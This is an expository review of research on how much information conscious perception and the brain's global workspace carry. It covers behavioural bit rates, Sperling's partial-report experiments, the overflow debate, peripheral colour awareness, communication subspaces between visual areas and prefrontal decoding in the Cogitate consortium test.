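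Tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it give similar rates, so the fingers are not the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of about 12 bits per second.

| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
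|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 1 bit per character, 10 characters per second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Recognising drawings in a brief display | 20 bits in half a second | 40 |

The last row comes from a 1956 study in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most recognised two. If each drawing shows one of 1,000 things an adult can name, two drawings amount to 20 bits. Zheng and Meister also list rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, though they note that the speech figure still includes some of the redundancy of language.

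They treat all these numbers as the same order of magnitude because they want to explain a much larger gap. A cone cell in the eye can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and change about 20 times per second, so its capacity is about 270 bits per second. Together, the 6 million cones of one eye could transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Behaviour uses about one in every 100 million of those bits.

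That ratio compares a maximum capacity with a rate of actual use. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, and Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the human retina sends about 10 million. At that rate, behaviour would still use only one bit in a million.

The difference between 5 and 40 bits per second matters more for the workspace than for the paradox. At one broadcast every 200 milliseconds, these rates give 1 and 8 bits per broadcast. A free choice of 25 directions out of 100,000 would carry about 332 bits. If the behavioural figures measured everything in the workspace, each broadcast would hold less information than the choice of one object from a thousand, which takes about 10 bits.

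### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks and memories, so his objection concerns the brain as a whole and not the bandwidth of the workspace.

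Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the figure of 10 bits per second counts choices that change the outcome of a task, made through a natural body and a fixed way of responding. When an expert turns a face of a Rubik's cube, the figure includes the choice of turn but not the coordination of fingers, grip and touch. Jiang thinks such slow, high-level choices can organise very complex behaviour, but he leaves open whether a faster internal stream of plans or meanings exists and treats its size as an empirical question.

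Information theory shows that if information passes from a scene to a percept and from the percept to an action, the action cannot carry more information about the scene than the percept did, though it can carry far less. The information rate of behaviour is therefore a minimum for what people perceive and does not set a maximum. It isn't a firm minimum for the workspace, since some of the information that guides a practised typist's fingers may never enter it.

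Zheng and Meister reply that the feeling of rich detail is an illusion. People see detail and colour poorly away from the centre of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can say little about the scene around them. The dinner-party test also involves memory, though, because the guests answer after they have stopped looking.

They also doubt that much detail enters the brain unnoticed. Kittens that grew up among vertical stripes saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Learning the new range perfectly would take only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this measures how much the cortex's wiring can change through months of exposure, which may be a tiny fraction of what the cortex represents at a given moment.

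The kind of report an experiment allows can also limit the estimate. *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* discusses the suggestion that standard tasks miss much of what people experience, such as complex shapes and spatial relations, and that researchers should also study free descriptions and drawings by skilled artists. A drawing can contain far more information than a button press, but it takes minutes or hours, so the artist has to rely on memory or look again.

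### Asking after the display has gone

In 1960 George Sperling found a way to measure how much visual information viewers have available without making them report all of it. His method works like an exam, in which a few randomly chosen questions show how much of a course a student knows.

Sperling flashed letters for 50 milliseconds, in one version showing three rows of four. When viewers tried to name all 12, they managed four or five. In the partial-report condition, a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to name, and viewers named about three of its four letters. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to name, they must have had about three letters available in every row, or nine in total. If each letter is one of 20 consonants, nine letters amount to about 39 bits and four and a half to about 19.

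When Sperling then delayed the tone, the advantage shrank within a few hundred milliseconds and was gone after about a second. By then viewers retained only the four or five letters they could have named without the tone.

Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme (2003) found a longer-lasting version of the effect. They showed viewers eight horizontal or vertical rectangles for half a second, then a blank, then the rectangles again, sometimes with one turned by 90 degrees. A line marked the rectangle that might have changed. When the line appeared only after the rectangles had returned, viewers performed as if they remembered about four of them. When it appeared during the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the first display had gone, they performed as if they remembered six or seven. The additional memories seem to last until new objects appear in the same places and overwrite them.

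In both experiments, therefore, there is more information before selection than after it. The cue determines which of the stored letters or rectangles a person can report, without adding any to the store.

### Does experience overflow access?

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that viewers in Sperling's task usually say they saw all the letters, although they can name only a few. The philosopher Ned Block thinks they are right. He argued at length in 2007 that the cue shows specific information about nearly all the letters was present before viewers knew which ones would matter, but that only about four letters can enter the working memory that report depends on. He thinks the best explanation is that people experience almost every letter in specific detail and most of this detail never becomes accessible, which he describes as experience overflowing access.

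Block's overflow argument depends on the workspace being narrow, because if all 12 letters entered it, nothing would overflow. Dehaene and other workspace theorists also think most of the letters stay outside it. They call such information preconscious, meaning it is strong enough to enter the workspace but has not attracted attention. They and Block agree that the broadcast holds a few letters, but disagree about whether anyone experiences the others.

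In *How rich is consciousness?* (2010), Sid Kouider and colleagues gave a different reply, proposing that people can be aware of an object at some levels and not at others. A viewer might access the curves and strokes of a letter but not its identity, and then fill in the identity from expectation. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group put rotated or flipped letters into the uncued rows. Viewers often failed to notice them and believed that they had seen only real letters.

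If awareness is partial in this way, counting only the four fully identified letters understates what the broadcast carries. Four consonants amount to about 17 bits, and one bit about each of the other eight, such as whether it is round or angular, would raise the total to about 25.

Other critics have suggested that viewers experience a grid full of letters without experiencing most of them as any particular letter. Encoding this generic experience takes very few bits, and viewers who had it could still sincerely report, "I saw all the letters."

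The philosopher Ian Phillips questioned a different step in 2011. Block assumes that the experience of the letters is complete before the tone sounds. But perception takes time, and later events can change how earlier ones appear, so the tone may help determine which letters people experience in detail. Claire Sergent and colleagues later found some support for this. Drawing people's attention to the location of a faint striped patch, up to 400 milliseconds after it had disappeared, made them more likely to report having seen it. On Phillips's account, the workspace would need room for only one row of letters, which would enter after the tone. His account fits Sperling's task better than Landman's, where the 1.5-second delay is a long time for an experience to remain unsettled.

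*Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, published in November 2025, reanalyses 16 imaging studies and argues that a common fallacy has probably led researchers to overestimate how much the brain processes unconsciously. Researchers find that people cannot discriminate a stimulus significantly better than chance, see a significant effect of it in the brain scan, and infer that the brain contains more information than people can report. But one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a difference between the two, so researchers have to directly compare how sensitive the scan and people's responses are to the stimulus.

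### Averages over many objects

Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, try to explain why perception feels rich without claiming that people experience more than they can access. They argue that people see more than the handful of objects that models of attention and working memory allow, but much less than they think they do. On their account, perception outside the few attended objects consists of ensemble statistics, such as the average size, colour or orientation of a group.

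In an early experiment by Dan Ariely, described in *Value associations bias ensemble perception*, viewers saw up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second and then judged whether a test circle was larger or smaller than the average. They could estimate the average to within about 4%, but they couldn't tell whether a particular circle had been in the display.

Broadcasting an average takes few bits. If the circles vary in size by a factor of two, an estimate of their average size that is accurate to within 4% picks out one of about nine sizes, which takes roughly 3 bits. Giving the sizes of all 16 circles with the same precision would take about 50 bits. A workspace could thus include something about every region of a scene with few bits, although most of the detail would be lost.

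Dennett and colleagues hold that such statistics, together with the attended objects, account for all of perceptual experience. *An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that if people experienced a group of unequal circles only through their average size, the circles would all look the same size, and they don't. If the summary also included the spread of sizes, a viewer could tell that the circles differ, but not how large any one of them is.

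*Demystifying visual awareness* proposes that the visual system computes many statistics from the image itself, across the whole visual field and whatever it contains, rather than one average for each group of objects. On this view, the limits found in experiments come from how complex a decision people can make with this information. If so, the broadcast could have quite high bandwidth, and the limit would be in the processes that use it.

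There is some evidence that the visual system stores more about a group of items than people can report. In *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception* (Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues, 2021), people searched for an odd item among varied distractors. Their search behaviour reflected the shape of the distractor distribution, but when asked directly, they could distinguish sets of distractors only by mean and variance. By the functional definition, the mean and variance were accessible and the shape was not.

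Researchers still dispute where the averaging happens. *The perceptual average in ensemble representation*, from November 2025, argues that the brain computes the average from stored memories, possibly without awareness, rather than in perception. If so, the average would be less useful as a substitute for individual objects, because the brain would need to remember some of those objects to compute it.

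### Colour at the edge of vision

If people had constant access to the colours around them, they should notice when most of those colours vanish. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested this with virtual-reality headsets that tracked where viewers were looking. The 160 viewers had no task except to look around scenes such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street performance. The fifth and last trial began in full colour. Then, over about five seconds, the scene faded to grey except for a circle that followed the viewer's gaze, and the periphery stayed grey for eight more seconds.

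| Radius of the coloured area | Viewers who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

Each group had 40 viewers. In one group, only a circle with a radius of 10 degrees, less than 5% of the visual field, stayed in colour, and 30% of the viewers did not notice the loss of colour elsewhere. When the experimenters showed viewers the effect afterwards, all of them could see it clearly, which rules out the eye as the main limit.

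In a second experiment, 20 people knew about the fading and watched the periphery for it. On average, they could detect the loss of colour only if it began within about 37.5 degrees of the centre. A circle of that size still covers less than a third of the visual field.

These results count against a broadcast that always includes the colour of the whole scene. They fit one in which peripheral colour is available, like the uncued rows in Sperling's display, and enters the broadcast when viewers attend to it. They do not refute Block, who can say that viewers experienced the change from colour to grey without having access to it. But that reply requires giving up viewers' reports as evidence, and the argument from Sperling's experiment began with such reports.

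People can fail to notice things even when their visual system has enough information to perceive them in colour. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, used a model of human contrast and colour sensitivity to estimate what people could see in natural scenes. He found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness or sharpness between the centre and the periphery, apart from a coarser spatial scale in the periphery.

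Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people can pick up a summary of colours outside attention without doing worse at the task they are attending to. Zohar Bronfman and colleagues reported in 2014 that viewers who had to remember letters from one row could also judge how varied the colours in the other rows were, without remembering fewer letters. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* (2022) repeated the test and extended it further from the centre of gaze, where it found evidence against the claim that these judgements leave letter memory unaffected. The result matters because, as the paper notes, the region outside the central fovea makes up 99% of the visual field.

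One explanation for why the periphery feels detailed is inflation, a tendency to overestimate how well one sees there. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, review an experiment in which neighbouring patterns made a peripheral target harder to judge. When people got the target wrong, they were more confident with the neighbours present than without them. Beatson and colleagues argue that the experiment cannot show that people are especially overconfident about the periphery, because it did not compare peripheral with central vision.

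The visual system may fill in some of what people perceive by extending what it samples at the centre of gaze into the periphery and inferring the rest from what it has learned about similar scenes. The resulting picture could be detailed and involve many active features. But the added colours and textures would carry no new information about the scene, because they would follow from what the system already had. A broadcast could therefore have many dimensions but carry few bits, as in a code whose features are always activated in fixed groups.

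Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, used virtual reality to test whether memory of a scene affects awareness of colour in peripheral vision. Twelve people studied five scenes. Each was later shown either part of one scene or a plain grey image, then turned their head towards an adjacent part of the scene, which was grey outside a central circle. Two of the six people who had seen part of the scene (33%) noticed the missing colour, and none of the six who had seen the grey image did. Chance alone would put both people who noticed in that group 23% of the time, so the idea needs a larger test.

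Which changes people notice in an image may depend on a small number of features. Cohen et al. (2022), in *The Bandwidth of Perceptual Awareness Is Constrained by Specific High-Level Visual Features*, measured how often observers noticed different changes to images and looked for the layers and features of artificial vision networks that best predicted the results. Features in the higher layers predicted how often people noticed a change about as well as the noise in the data allowed, and a very small fraction of those features was enough. This would be consistent with a workspace that has few active features, but the accuracy of the predictions does not show that the brain uses the same features as the artificial networks.

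## How many dimensions of activity do brain areas share?

By recording from two brain areas at once, researchers can count how many patterns of activity in one area go along with changes in the other. Behavioural experiments, which measure what people can report, don't show how information passes between areas. In the best-known experiment with paired recordings, the number of shared patterns was about two. In other recordings, though, responses within a single visual area spanned hundreds of dimensions.

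### Predicting one visual area from another

João Semedo and colleagues published the two-area experiment in 2019, and Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), describes it in detail. The team placed electrodes in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in V2, a neighbouring area that receives much of its input from V1. They showed three anaesthetised macaques drifting stripes in eight orientations, presenting each orientation 400 times for 1.28 seconds each time, and counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond windows.

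A neuron responds slightly differently each time the same stripes appear. Semedo subtracted each neuron's average response and kept only these fluctuations, so if V1 and V2 still varied together, it could not be because both were responding to the same picture.

He then applied a method called reduced-rank regression, which starts as ordinary regression. For each V2 neuron, one finds the weighted sum of V1 neurons that best predicts its fluctuations. In matrix form,

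Y = XB

where each row of X holds the V1 fluctuations in one time window, the same row of Y holds the V2 fluctuations, and each column of B holds the weights for one V2 neuron. With 100 neurons in V1 and 22 in V2, B has 2,200 weights.

The next step is to find the m directions along which the predictions XB vary most and discard the rest. Each V2 neuron's weights are then a mixture of the same m patterns of V1 activity. With m = 2, about 240 numbers replace the 2,200. Semedo tested each value of m on data left out of the fit and chose the smallest one whose predictions were within the margin of error of the best. The m patterns make up the communication subspace.

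For comparison, he set aside some V1 neurons, matched them to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate, and predicted their activity from the rest of V1. These are the averages over 40 data sets:

| Neurons to predict | Variance predicted | V1 dimensions needed | Dimensions in their own activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Other V1 neurons | 12.9% | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Predicting V2 activity took fewer dimensions of V1 activity than predicting other V1 activity did, even though V2 activity was more complex. A weaker link between the areas can't explain this, because V1 activity predicted V2 at least as well as it predicted other V1 activity. The prediction percentages are low, but Semedo's simulations gave similar ones when the spikes were random or when the electrodes missed most of the V1 neurons that provide input.

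The small number of dimensions that V1 and V2 share probably comes from how the connection weights are arranged, rather than from how few V1 neurons project to V2. Semedo simulated 10,000 neurons and found 15.6 dimensions when only 5% of them projected to the target, against 15.2 when all of them did. Neurons that don't project can still predict the target if they fluctuate together with neurons that do. The estimate fell to 4.6 only when Semedo built the connection weights from five basic patterns.

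### Why some activity stays private

Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If the rates change from 20 and 30 spikes per second to 35 and 15, the sum is still 50, so the muscle's response doesn't change. A direction in which activity can change without affecting the muscle, such as one rate rising while the other falls by the same amount, is called a null direction for that muscle.

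In 2014 Matthew Kaufman and colleagues used this idea to explain how a monkey can plan a reach without moving, even though its motor cortex is already active. They found that activity during planning mostly avoided the directions that drive the muscles during movement. The cortex therefore needs no separate gate to hold the movement back.

The same arithmetic applies to V1 and V2. If V2 responds to only two dimensions of the activity of 100 V1 neurons, the other 98 are null directions, and activity along them does not affect V2. These null directions carried much of V1's activity. The largest fluctuations that V1 neurons shared were not the ones that best predicted V2. After Semedo removed all the V1 activity in the subspace that predicted V2, the remaining activity still predicted other V1 neurons with 31% of the original accuracy.

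Adam Kohn, one of the study's leaders, said in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that "signals can be shared downstream or kept private." In the same article, his colleague Byron Yu suggested that each downstream area might have its own subspace, so that V1 could send colour to one area and motion to another. That would be selective routing, nearly the opposite of a broadcast. A message can reach many areas only if its pattern has a component in each area's subspace. Two narrow links from V1 don't show whether such a pattern exists, because they may carry the same message or two unrelated ones.

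The word "communication" also implies more than the method can show. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses "interaction subspaces" instead when the regression compares activity in the two areas at the same instant. This comparison cannot by itself show which area influenced the other, or whether a third area drove both. V2 sends signals back to V1, and Semedo found that V1 tended to lead V2 early in each stimulus, while V2 led later.

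Javadzadeh (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested causation directly by briefly silencing V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. The higher area's influence on V1 changed even faster when the image predicted a reward. A link that is narrow at any one moment could therefore carry many different patterns over a second or two.

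### Ten thousand neurons and 2,800 images

Also in 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported on about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The mice saw some 2,800 photographs, each of them twice. The team used the repeats to separate noise from the part of the response that depended on the image, which recurs when the image is shown again.

They then ranked the dimensions of the image-related activity by variance. The variance of the nth dimension was close to proportional to 1/n, so the tenth dimension had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the thousandth had about a thousandth. This is a power law, so the variance falls gradually, with no sharp cutoff after which the remaining dimensions are negligible.

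Stringer and colleagues explained the exponent as a compromise. A code carries the most information if all its dimensions have equal variance, because then no neuron repeats another's signal. But the later dimensions tend to reflect finer details of an image. If they had too much variance, two almost identical photographs would evoke very different patterns, and a decoder that had learned to recognise one would fail on the other. The team proved that a code can be smooth, meaning that similar images evoke similar patterns, only if the variance falls at least about as fast as 1/n, and in mouse V1 it seemed to fall right at that limit.

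Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that the original method gave biased estimates of the variances. When they reanalyzed the same recordings, the variance fell as about 1/n^0.5 over the first ten dimensions and as about 1/n^1.2 after that. The code is still smooth by this estimate, but it is not at the theoretical limit, which weakens the explanation.

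Their correction makes the code narrower by one measure and wider by another. Capturing 75% of the variance takes 902 dimensions under an exact 1/n law but only 357 with the bend. Yet the participation ratio is 1.68 times higher with the bend. For 10,000 neurons and an exact 1/n law, the ratio is just under 60, so the corrected value is close to 100. The ratio rises because the first ten dimensions, which hold about 30% of the variance, share it more equally than they would under a 1/n law. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested, but the code still has far more than two dimensions.

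Humans and macaques show similar curves. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* found a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in humans and mice. The high-variance dimensions changed over large stretches of cortex, and the low-variance ones over small stretches. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to one in macaque V1, though from only 166 neurons.

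This evidence conflicts with the view that each stage of visual processing reduces the number of dimensions until only the few that drive behaviour are left, a view that *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* questions. However, Chorghay, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, found power laws in most human visual areas but not in certain higher ones.

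### How far the count depends on the recording

Three points lie in a plane, so the responses to three images cannot reveal more than two dimensions of variation, however many the brain uses. The number of recorded neurons also limits how many dimensions a study can find. Semedo's data sets each had between 15 and 31 V2 neurons, so they could not have revealed hundreds of dimensions.

The estimates also depend on the number of trials. With 100 presentations of each grating instead of 400, Semedo could identify only about one dimension for V2 and one for the other V1 neurons. In his simulations without a limit on the weights, the method found about 15 dimensions when the true number was 30. He therefore claims only that V1 shares fewer dimensions with V2 than with itself, a difference that grew as he added trials. He does not present 2.2 as the absolute number of dimensions that V1 and V2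 share.

Each of his dimension counts also applies to only one grating orientation. When he used the subspace for one grating to predict V2's response to a grating at right angles, accuracy fell to about 75% of what the second grating's own subspace achieved. The subspaces overlap but are not identical, so V2 may use more than two dimensions of V1 over many images.

Simple stimuli can also evoke complex activity. Orientation is a single variable, yet the conference abstract *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* reports that mouse V1 responses to finely spaced gratings follow a power law, which falls much less steeply than standard models of smoothly tuned neurons predict. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analysed between 17,631 and 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice and found no limit to the information about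 small changes in orientation as the population grew.

The estimated number of shared dimensions may change even when the connections between two areas do not. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* applied reduced-rank regression to simulated networks, sampling 50 neurons from a sender and 50 from a receiver. When inhibition inside the receiver spread more widely, this estimate fell because the receiver's activity depended more on its own dynamics.

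The two 2019 findings are compatible because one concerns average responses to thousands of images within an area, and the other concerns fluctuations around a single response across two areas. V1 could represent an image in hundreds of dimensions and pass on only some of them. Semedo also found a communication subspace with naturalistic images, and between V1 and a later visual area, V4, in alert monkeys, so the selectivity is probably a property of the brain. The estimate of two shared dimensions depends mostly on the recordings, and it is unknown what it would be with 10,000 neurons in each area and 2,800 images.

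### Many areas at once

The tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes low-dimensional links as common between pairs of brain regions. But a global workspace broadcasts to many regions, so the important question is how the links from one region relate to each other.

In *Multiplexed subspaces route neural activity across brain-wide networks* (2025), Camden MacDowell, Timothy Buschman and colleagues recorded neurons in eight regions of the mouse brain while imaging activity across the surface of the cortex. Within each region, different dimensions of activity correlated with activity in different networks of areas. The networks overlapped, and which of them was active changed from moment to moment. When a region's activity aligned with one of these dimensions, activity rose in the areas linked to that dimension.

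In this picture, a single dimension reaches several areas but not all of them, and different dimensions seem to reach different, overlapping sets of areas. A region could switch from a private signal to a widely shared one by changing its pattern of activity, without any change in its connections. The evidence is correlational, and the study did not test whether areas that share a dimension extract the same content from it.

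The largest data set is the International Brain Laboratory's brain-wide map, published in September 2025. It pools recordings of about 620,000 neurons in 279 areas, from 139 mice that turned a wheel to report which side a striped patch had appeared on. Activity related to movement and reward was present almost everywhere, while activity related to the patch was less widespread. But each session covered only a few areas, so the map shows where information is available, not how many dimensions the areas share. The codes within individual areas may be high-dimensional throughout. *Weakly structured selectivity and high-dimensional representations across the cortical hierarchy* (2025), a conference poster, reports such codes well beyond the visual system.

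### A plane for each remembered item

The number of dimensions can also depend on how many items an area holds. In 2022 Yang Xie, Liping Wang and colleagues, including Dehaene, published recordings of thousands of neurons in macaque prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw up to three dots light up one after another, each at one of six locations, waited, and then reproduced the sequence.

During the wait, the prefrontal activity was roughly a sum of three parts, one each for the locations of the first, second and third dots. Each part lay in its own plane, in which the six locations formed a ring. The planes were close to perpendicular, so a decoder using the first dot's plane could find that dot's location wherever the other dots were. The arrangement also held for new sequences. Many neurons contributed to more than one plane.

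Three items thus take up about six dimensions. If no location repeats, there are 120 possible sequences of three, so those six dimensions carry about 7 bits. This arrangement is one solution to the binding problem, because each location falls in the plane for its position in the sequence. "Top, then left" and "left, then top" therefore produce different patterns, even though they involve the same two locations. The drawback is that each further item requires two more dimensions.

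The three planes could be a short-term store outside the workspace, so they don't necessarily contradict Dehaene's limit of one conscious object. Xie and colleagues recorded only from the prefrontal cortex, so their data can't show which of the three locations other areas were reading during the wait.

### One signal and the whole repertoire

All these figures describe the width of a signal, within an area or between areas. Other researchers count the states that the whole brain passes through over minutes, called its repertoire. Signal width and repertoire can change independently. If a brain divides its time equally among seven states, learning which state it is in provides 2.8 bits. This drops to 1.7 bits if the brain spends 70% of the time in one state and 5% in each of the others, even if every state involves the same number of neurons and dimensions as before.

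In 2015 Pablo Barttfeld, Lynn Uhrig and colleagues scanned macaques awake and under the anaesthetic propofol, and sorted the changing correlations between brain regions into recurring states. The awake brains moved through a varied set of states, many of which differed from the brain's anatomical wiring. Under propofol, the brains spent most of their time in states that closely followed the wiring.

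*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (Smith, 2026) reviews a related measure, the perturbational complexity index. To measure it, researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and record how the electrical response spreads. The response is widespread and varied when people are awake or dreaming, and local or uniform when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

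Smith nevertheless concludes that conscious experience consistently goes with "low-dimensional subspaces or manifolds" of neural activity. This is plausible if "low" means low relative to the number of neurons in the brain, but the same would be true of almost any coordinated activity. If it means lower than during unconsciousness, the evidence points the other way, because the repertoire of activity shrinks and the response to a pulse becomes simpler when consciousness is lost. Smith grants that low dimensionality is not enough, since an epileptic seizure can also reduce the number of dimensions. Smith adds that working memory and movement plans can be low-dimensional without conscious experience, and that the dimensions researchers find depend on their method. Smith's argument rests on several properties occurring together, and the number of dimensions adds little to it.

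Most of the studies of shared dimensions did not measure conscious access. Semedo's main recordings came from anaesthetised monkeys, so a narrow link between V1 and V2 exists even when an animal can report nothing. Stringer's mice were awake but did not have to respond to the photographs. Xie's experiment came closest to a test of access, because the monkeys had to use what they remembered, but it did not compare dots they had noticed with dots they had missed.

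## What reaches the frontal cortex when a stimulus becomes conscious?

In the neuronal version of the theory, workspace neurons are especially common in the prefrontal cortex, so activity there should reflect whatever a person consciously sees. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, defends a strong form of this claim, that the prefrontal cortex should contain a vector code for every conscious feature, even when the person doesn't have to report it. If someone sees a face turned to the left, a good enough recording from the prefrontal cortex should reveal that it is a face, whose face it is and which way it points. So far, recordings from people have revealed that it is a face much more clearly than whose face it is or which way it points.

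### A word with and without a mask

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) list ignition first among the signatures of conscious access, and researchers have since looked for something similar in a language model. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) gives three conditions for ignition. Neurons in the visual cortex must explicitly represent the stimulus. Their activity must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a network that includes parietal and prefrontal areas. Signals going up from the visual areas and back down to them must then reinforce each other until the activity sustains itself.

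The team tested this in ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A word appeared for 29 milliseconds between two masks, which made it invisible. On other trials the team left out the second mask, and the patients could read the word. The patients judged the emotional tone of visible words well above chance, but were at chance for masked words. To isolate the response to the word, the team subtracted the response to a blank screen shown in the same way.

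| Lobe | Electrodes | Responded to masked words | Responded to visible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital | 55 | 22 | 42 |
| Temporal | 78 | 11 | 49 |
| Parietal | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Frontal | 19 | 6 | 18 |

For about the first 200 milliseconds, masked and visible words produced similar activity in the visual areas. The response to masked words then faded, while the response to visible words grew and spread. On average, the effect of a masked word lasted 60 milliseconds and the effect of a visible word lasted 378 milliseconds. Only visible words made distant parts of the brain oscillate in step.

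The frontal result comes from only 19 electrodes, and large parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the frontal pole had none. Removing the mask gives the brain a clearer image and lets the patient do the task, so some of the extra activity may reflect better visual input or the decision about the word. The comparison with a blank screen also can't show how much detail about the word reaches the frontal cortex, because 18 of the 19 electrodes could have responded even if every word had produced exactly the same frontal response.

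### All or nothing, with or without a task

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol et al., 2021) avoided the problem of unequal stimuli by using sounds that people sometimes hear and sometimes miss. Twenty participants listened for a vowel in continuous noise while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The vowel was played at five levels around the point where they could just hear it.

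Earlier experiments had found that average brain activity rises steeply around this threshold, but an average can't show whether each response is all-or-none. Suppose the response is 10 when a person hears the sound and 0 when they miss it, and they hear it half the time. The average is 5, the same as if every trial produced a response of 5. But the all-or-none responses have a standard deviation of 5, while the graded responses vary only because of background noise. All-or-none responses should therefore vary most at the threshold and less for sounds that people nearly always hear or nearly always miss.

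The responses varied in this way from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the sound, and were graded before that. Sergent and colleagues could also tell from brain activity, with fair accuracy, whether a person would report hearing the vowel, even though they had fitted their model without the reports.

In a separate session, the same people heard the sounds while doing unrelated tasks. The two-state pattern remained, and it predicted whether people would answer "the sound" when asked at random moments what was on their mind. But the P300 disappeared. Workspace theorists had proposed this large, late brain wave as a signature of conscious access. Sergent and colleagues suggest that without a task, conscious access involves a "global playground", a network of areas that share a representation for a few hundred milliseconds with no particular purpose. In their account, a task also engages decision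 processes.

Their analysis placed part of the late activity in the inferior frontal cortex, whether or not participants had a task. But they acknowledge that scalp recordings can misplace activity and that this signal may have come from the temporal lobe. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for all-or-none entry than for the involvement of the frontal cortex.

Dehaene now accepts that the P3b, the part of the P300 at issue, is not a universal signature of conscious access. He puts more weight on metastability, meaning that a pattern of activity stays stable long enough for a decoder trained at one moment to work a little later. The evidence for metastability is conflicting. Cohen (2024) found a brain response at 250 to 300 milliseconds that tracked awareness with or without a report, but decoders worked across time only when people had to report what they saw. Dehaene cites a 2026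 reanalysis he co-authored, which found stable patterns in three experiments whenever people were aware of a picture.

Even if ignition is all-or-none, what enters the workspace can be detailed. Whether a sound enters is at most one bit of information, but when people heard the vowel, their response still grew as the vowel became louder relative to the noise. Measuring how much information enters requires an experiment that varies the content.

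### A test agreed in advance

The Cogitate Consortium ran such an experiment to compare workspace theory with integrated information theory. The latter equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants, of whom 120 were in a magnetic resonance scanner (fMRI), 102 had magnetic recordings taken from outside the head (MEG) and 34 were patients with electrodes in the brain.

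Everyone saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like "false fonts". Each category had 20 members, shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants looked for two rare targets, either a particular face and a particular object or a particular letter and a particular false font. The other two categories were irrelevant to the task in that block, and orientation was irrelevant in every block.

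The content test would support workspace theory if decoders could read both category and orientation from prefrontal activity. To check whether the category signal depended on the task, the teams trained decoders on blocks where faces and objects were irrelevant to the task and tested them on blocks where these stimuli were relevant, and vice versa.

| Property | Method | Chance | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
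|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Electrodes in the brain | 50% | over 95% | about 70% |
| Face or object | fMRI | 50% | about 75% | about 60% |
| Orientation of a face | Electrodes in the brain | 33% | about 95% | no better than chance |
| Orientation of a face | fMRI | 33% | about 45% | no better than chance |
| Orientation of a face | MEG | 33% | about 75% | 35% |

The 35% was significantly above chance, but the signal may have leaked from areas further back. In the intracranial recordings, the back of the cortex also carried information about which object, letter or false font a person was seeing, though not which face. The prefrontal cortex carried none of this information.

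Specifying one of these images takes just under 8 bits: 2 for the category, 4.3 for the member and 1.5 for the orientation, since half the images were front views. A decoder that distinguishes faces from objects 70% of the time extracts only about 0.12 bits per image. That figure is a minimum, since better recordings or a better decoder might extract more, but it is far less than a code for every conscious feature would contain.

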